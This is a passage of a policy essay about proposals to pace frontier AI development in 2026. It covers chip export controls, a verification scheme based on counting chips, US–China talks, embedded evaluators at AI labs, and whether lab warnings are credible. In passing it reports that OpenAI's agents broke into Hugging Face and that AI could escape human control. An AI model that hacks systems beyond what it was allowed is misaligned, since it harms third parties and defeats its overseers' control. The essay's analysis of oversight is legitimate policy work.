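US export controls on chips seem to be partly working. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that Huawei would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and foreign data centres that rent out American chips. A new US rule, in force since 19 November, targets those data centres. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, expects the gap between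 its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely.

The controls could undermine the talks, because a threat gives a negotiator leverage only if she would drop it in return for something. If the United States means to keep the controls whatever China does, China gains little by agreeing to pace its AI development. Salib's version avoids this problem because he would trade the threat for a deal. The MIRI draft also avoids it, because its export controls apply mainly to countries outside the agreement. Amodei would apply them to China, the country he wants as a partner. He could reply that a US lead is worth more than a Chinese promise nobody can yet verify, but then his plan would rely mostly on the lead, with global coordination as a bonus.

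Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because if AI may soon be powerful enough to escape human control, a country that leads in building it won't necessarily control it. This seems right about a lead in raw capability, but a lead is more useful if careful developers use it to slow down.

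The new rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the two leaders left unresolved. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the curbs would test the truce between the two countries.

### What inspectors could see

The MIRI draft assumes that neither side trusts the other. It relies on chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are specialised, expensive and made by a concentrated industry. The draft would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues would check compliance in four steps:

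1. **Find existing chips.** Intelligence agencies and police would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections on demand.
2. **Track new ones** from the factory onwards, so that nobody can smuggle them out of the system.
3. **Bring them together.** Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.
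4. **Watch how people use them.** Inspectors with physical access would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of this work.

Some arithmetic supports the limit of 16 chips, though it sounds extreme. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while 1,600 would need only 18 days. At the same price per chip, 1,600 cost about $50 million, which many governments and companies could afford. Finding most of the world's chips therefore isn't enough, because the risk depends on the number that inspectors miss.

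Better algorithms gradually undermine this, as they would any limit on scale. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after five years 16 hidden chips could do in about a week what would have taken them five years at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The draft's restrictions on research would be harder to check than its limits on chips. It would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and on checks that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Its authors think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

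That reasoning is weaker if AI agents do the research. An inspector can interview a scientist, but a company can start another thousand agents on chips that it officially uses to serve customers. The 2025 draft concedes that if AI could automate much of AI research, controls would be needed on running models as well as training them, and that these controls would be more invasive. METR's assessment is that AI has since become the main reason for Anthropic's faster progress, so part of the draft's scheme may already need revising.

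Pacing is especially hard to verify. Amodei's waiting period restricts how a company uses a finished model internally, which an outsider counting chips could hardly detect. Embedded evaluators could detect it, but a deal with China would require each country to admit evaluators the other trusts into its most valuable companies, at the risk of leaking secrets. A ban on very large training runs is much more drastic than a waiting period, but in some ways easier to verify. Countries could make pacing easier to verify by limiting how fast the size of training runs may grow, though this would do less to slow research by AI agents.

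The Chinese commentary makes a related complaint about OpenAI, which hides its reasoning models' full chain of thought from the public. The writer argues that outsiders can only choose whether to believe what the company reports about the risks, and proposes open models that anybody can check. Publishing a model lets outsiders test it, but it doesn't show what its developer is training next.

### What governments have done

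Governments have responded to the calls with reviews, talks and statements of principle, and very little that limits speed:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US executive order on reviewing models | Voluntary | It may delay a release by up to 30 days |
| 21–23 September | Declaration and speeches at the UN | Political | No |
| 25–26 September | US–China incident channel and dialogue | Agreed by both governments | No |
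| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | No |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Voluntary | No |
| 19 November | US licensing rule for chips in foreign data centres | Binding | Indirectly, for Chinese companies |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework | Request | No |
| 30 November | Britain's Manchester Compact | Proposal | No |

#### The United States

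The June order lets developers submit their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, quotes the White House insisting that it was not overseeing all new models. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, still sees a real change from July 2025, when the administration planned to dismantle rules to win a race.

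The administration has sometimes gone further than its order, as when it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had Anthropic suspend its models. Those interventions show that a government can slow releases quickly. But the administration published no criteria for them, and an investor in both companies complained to Axios that it is hard to build with "a moving target". The companies could also keep using and improving the models internally.

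The White House Accord came on 29 September. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
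2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The third commitment is the most useful for pacing because it brings in an outside auditor. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals still don't learn whether the company is keeping its word. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could eventually use those meetings to discuss how fast to move.

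#### The United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, and in September to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They don't use the same name for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government announcing an "AI" one. (Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to replace it, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are only about superintelligence.)

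Under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plans for the dialogue, the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the two governments made no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says neither side has explained publicly who will staff the alert channel or what happens after an alert.

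A channel like this could still prevent a disaster. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick, credible explanation would have mattered a great deal. Using the channel would also give the two sides practice in telling each other the truth about AI. But it carries only what a government chooses to report, so it can't detect a secret race, even if it builds trust.

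People outside government disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants the two countries to explicitly discuss how to moderate the speed of development. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) prefer a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. Their version is more likely to survive the next trade dispute. But export controls are where China most wants concessions, so the exchange probably can't grow into an agreement on pacing unless its terms change.

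In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi doesn't have to act on his call as long as Trump refuses, but it makes it harder to claim that China would reject any agreement. The United States could test that claim by offering one.

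#### The UN, Paris and Manchester

The September meetings at the UN came closest to endorsing pacing. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address. By Aguirre's count, 22 countries had adopted the declaration on human control the day before. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Amodei and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. These measures would help with verification but wouldn't slow anyone down.

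Aguirre wants countries to close their markets to companies that fail basic safety requirements. This is one of the few measures a country without frontier companies could take alone. Losing a small market wouldn't change a company's plans much, but losing the European Union's might. The EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to have a model withdrawn.

The signers of the Paris Call promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reported, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. That is much shorter than the five years between the AI Act's proposal and its enforcement. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

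Britain may have the best opportunity to follow up, because in 2027 it takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four guardrails that Andy Burnham wants in a Manchester Compact: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

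None of the guardrails limits the speed of AI development, even though Burnham's stated fear is a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The first guardrail might slow a company down if governments interpret it strictly, because a developer that couldn't tell when its model was going wrong would have to hold the model back. The third would provide some of the verification needed for a later agreement on speed, provided that the experts can look inside the companies and report to other governments.

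## Are the people making the calls credible?

Until outside experts can look inside the AI companies and report freely, the public has to rely largely on people who work there. Many of them own shares in the companies whose technology they warn about. Some critics therefore consider the warnings advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Others suspect regulatory capture. Still others see hypocrisy, because the companies could slow down on their own but don't. These charges need separate answers, since a company could, for example, honestly fear AI and still lobby for rules that hurt its rivals.

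### Hype

Critics made the hype charge loudly in June 2026, when Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, points out that the company had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing a week earlier, soon after investors had valued it at $965 billion. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote that the big companies were all jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus called the proposal an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option Anthropic didn't plan to take. (Marcus might himself accept a pause of several years, so he was objecting to the speaker more than to the idea.)

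The warnings may not be good for business. The investor Gavin Baker complains that Dario Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and fuelled opposition to data centres, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* A warning that impresses investors could also frighten voters, and the company would then face local planning disputes and demands for regulation.

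Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research is fairly direct evidence against the charge of hype. Brinsa reports that METR, which knew Anthropic's private estimate of the speedup was just below two, thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. A company trying to impress investors would probably have rounded up. Anthropic's caution was defensible, since it considered its estimate more likely too high than too low.

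Amodei also worked on AI's risks in 2016, five years before he and others founded Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give similar warnings though neither sells a frontier model. Commercial motives may well affect when a company publishes a warning and how dramatically it words it, but they don't explain why people are worried.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

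Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, when Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied to Baker in writing that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or spending on training. Sacks then wrote that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American driver-licensing offices, known for long queues), where models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such constraints.

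Suppose that complying with a law costs any company $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.03% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. Without an exemption, a law like this would do what Sacks fears. If it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, startups pay nothing, and the burden falls most heavily on a challenger that has just passed that threshold. The capture charge is therefore weak for startups and more plausible for mid-sized companies. Legislators could reduce the problem by making the requirements grow gradually with a company's size.

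Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in blind tests of web programming, at roughly 40% lower cost. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would have welcomed a ban on American businesses using such a model, but Amodei argued against one. He does want mandatory tests that open-weight models would also have to pass.

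Kahn compares AI regulation to food-safety rules for restaurants. Large chains can meet those rules more easily than small restaurants can, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and few people want to abolish the rules. A rule can benefit an established company and still be worth having. The comparison is less reassuring about competition, though, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

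### Hypocrisy

Sacks's best-known criticism is that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its warnings. After the company's proposal in June, he wrote that it compares AI to nuclear weapons and says self-improvement could end humanity, only to "race ahead anyway". Addressing the company, he concluded that it wants the government "to save us from... you". Quartz had made a similar criticism in January, after Amodei described AI's riches as a "trap". It said he was standing in the trap, "collecting revenue".

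The usual reply is that a company that stops alone only lets a less careful rival take the lead. That is a good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone and keep competing until it exists. A factory owner can support a pollution limit without closing her factory first. But the reply excuses a company only from restraint that would lose it the lead. Anthropic has since postponed a training run by six weeks and moved more than 100 people to safety work, so it evidently had some room to slow down and could probably have used some of it earlier.

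If the charge is true, it also does little to weaken the case for regulation, because there is more reason to regulate a company that builds a product it believes is dangerous than one that can restrain itself.

### What a motive can and can't show

A claim can be true even if the speaker has a motive for making it. When outsiders can check a claim themselves, as mathematicians can check a proof, they can ignore who made it. But AI companies hold much of the evidence about self-improvement, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust what the companies say about it.

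Bayes' rule gives a way to do this. After a warning,

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't)

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a company has seen something seriously dangerous, and that it would then warn the public nine times out of ten. How far its warning should move you depends on how likely it would be to warn if it had seen nothing:

| Chance that the company would warn anyway | Your estimate after the warning |
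|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% |

A strong commercial motive moves the company down the table until its warning isn't evidence either way. The motive doesn't push your estimate below 20%, because a company with something to sell is hardly more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. So critics who show that a company profits from its warnings have given a reason to disregard them, but not to think AI is safe.

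Sacrifices are better evidence than warnings because fewer people would make them without believing in the danger. Independent inspection could be better still, since outsiders would rely less on a company's word.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Anthropic has gone furthest in letting outsiders inspect it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish reasoned conclusions.

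Anthropic can't veto those conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Within three weeks, it had removed most of the key evidence from METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that wanted AI to progress more slowly would give that reason, but so would one protecting its trade secrets, so the redactions reveal little about Anthropic's motives.

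METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. Readers still can't check such a finding, but they know which parts they are taking on trust, whereas a company can leave things out of its own report without anyone noticing.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, for three reasons:

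- METR isn't independent enough. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would usually have to step aside.
- It is too small. Six evaluators for a company with more than 5,500 people on LinkedIn is about one for every 930.
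- Its authority depends on Anthropic, which can withdraw it at any time.

The point about authority is the hardest to answer. A law could fix it, and Amodei now asks for one. Independence is more complicated, because the people best able to notice what a frontier company is hiding tend to come from the same small field. METR is in a good position financially, since it takes no payment from Anthropic and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

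Anthropic's other large evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has the opposite problem, because it has an obvious financial reason to avoid upsetting its client. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed staff, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

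OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The scope matters because its limits kept outside investigators from checking OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in.

Letting in outside evaluators is some evidence against the hype charge, because a company that was inventing a danger would risk the evaluators publishing that they hadn't found it. It is weaker evidence against the hypocrisy charge, since the evaluators don't make either company slow down.

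### Delays and a resignation

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. At August's pace, Anthropic earns about $7.5 billion in six weeks. Its existing models would keep selling during a six-week delay, so suppose it lost 5% of that, or roughly $375 million. If a reputation for caution raised the company's value by 0.1%, its shareholders would gain almost $1 billion. A company that didn't believe its own warnings might therefore also choose to delay, at least if it kept its lead.

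OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as advertising, because OpenAI had to admit that its newest model had failed the company's safety standards. Some other delays in 2026, such as the staged release of GPT-5.6, shouldn't count as evidence of sincerity, because the US government imposed them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

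Jacob Coxon made a more personal sacrifice. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years in all, first at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He insisted the fears he described were not a "marketing stunt".

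Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, found that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness was unlikely to raise their price. His resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere.

It is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that people at the companies sometimes used "excessive paranoia" about China or each other to justify pushing ahead. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon didn't call either company's safety work fake. Coxon thought the work was inadequate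 given the pressure it was under, and that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may be more informative than the resignation. He agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on course to find one, though he believes the company is doing what it can. Nobody can check his personal estimate of the risk, but his admission about the plan is more credible because he is in a good position to know. It is also unlikely to be marketing, since it embarrasses his employer weeks before a share sale.

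### Conduct that supports the critics

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central safety commitment, a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead. He may have been right, but a promise that lapses when rivals don't match it isn't much of a constraint. The reversal is the best evidence for the hypocrisy charge against Anthropic. It also makes it harder to rely on Amodei's statement in November that the company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

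OpenAI's record on legislation is worse. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans and made them liable for some mass harms. OpenAI argued such rules should come from the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic at first objected to letting the state act before any harm had occurred, but after the bill was amended, Amodei wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's call in November for limits on superintelligence, has backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

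This lobbying supports the charge of hypocrisy but weakens the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would have had little reason to fight a bill aimed only at the most expensive models. OpenAI seems to have supported oversight in general more readily than particular laws.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published a letter denying any misconduct. Chan (2026) gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

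OpenAI says an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It hasn't said publicly which information or policies were involved.

Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

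Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a confidentiality rule while doing what they thought their job required. It would help to know what they shared and whether OpenAI has treated similar lapses by other staff the same way.

The dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. Embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from conversations with staff, and an employee who isn't sure what she may say to METR will probably say less. OpenAI did sign its agreement with METR the following month, so it hasn't shut evaluators out. It could reduce the problem by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish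 anyone who follows those rules.

#### The money

Anthropic's 26 October filing to go public shows who will be able to resist commercial pressure. A trust whose trustees may not directly own company shares elects most of the board. Through their own company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore have almost no power to make Anthropic speed up or slow down, though the trust's powers can be changed.

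The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. At the $965 billion valuation, a founder with 1% of the company would own $9.65 billion in shares and keep about $1.9 billion after donating 80%. The pledge makes greed a less likely explanation for what the founders say, though $1.9 billion is still a large financial stake in the share price. It doesn't make other motives less likely, such as wanting to win or to be the person who decides how AI turns out.

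### How widely people in the field share the concern

If only a few executives were worried, their motives would matter a great deal. The July 2026 statement on pacing shows that the concern extends well beyond them. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a count that Andrew Trask made on the evening of its launch, with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
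|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are small, but they are a minimum. The staff numbers include people in sales, law and other jobs far from research, and some employees may have agreed without signing or never been asked. Mowshowitz thinks far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. The differences between companies may partly reflect how safe it felt to sign. For example, Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so employees there risked little by signing too.

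Signing also doesn't mean that someone expects a catastrophe. The signers asked for the option to slow down, which someone could support while thinking it will probably never be needed. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the statement for "softpedaling" the danger, and Mowshowitz thinks it was deliberately ambiguous because that attracted more people. This counts against the charge of hype, since people trying to exaggerate a danger wouldn't choose such mild wording.

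Surveys reach researchers outside the companies, who have less to gain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest well-known one, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023. They contacted researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% took part, or 2,778 people. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median respondent said 5%. Other respondents were asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

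The second answer should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. So the figures are rough impressions, and the difference between 5% and 10% is too unreliable to base policy on. Still, they show that many researchers took the danger seriously before the companies began asking for ways to slow down. The low response rate could bias the result in either direction, since worried researchers may have been more eager to answer or less willing to spend time on a survey.

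The same survey shows much less agreement about what to do. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Slower progress didn't win a majority even though that assumption removes the fear of falling behind a rival, the main practical objection to slowing down.

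A later survey supports the same conclusion. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published answers from 475 people, mostly academics, in March 2025. About 70% opposed halting research on human-level general AI until people could fully control it, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce such AI. Without a response rate, it is hard to know how typical they were. Both surveys predate the events of summer 2026, so researchers' views may have changed a lot since.
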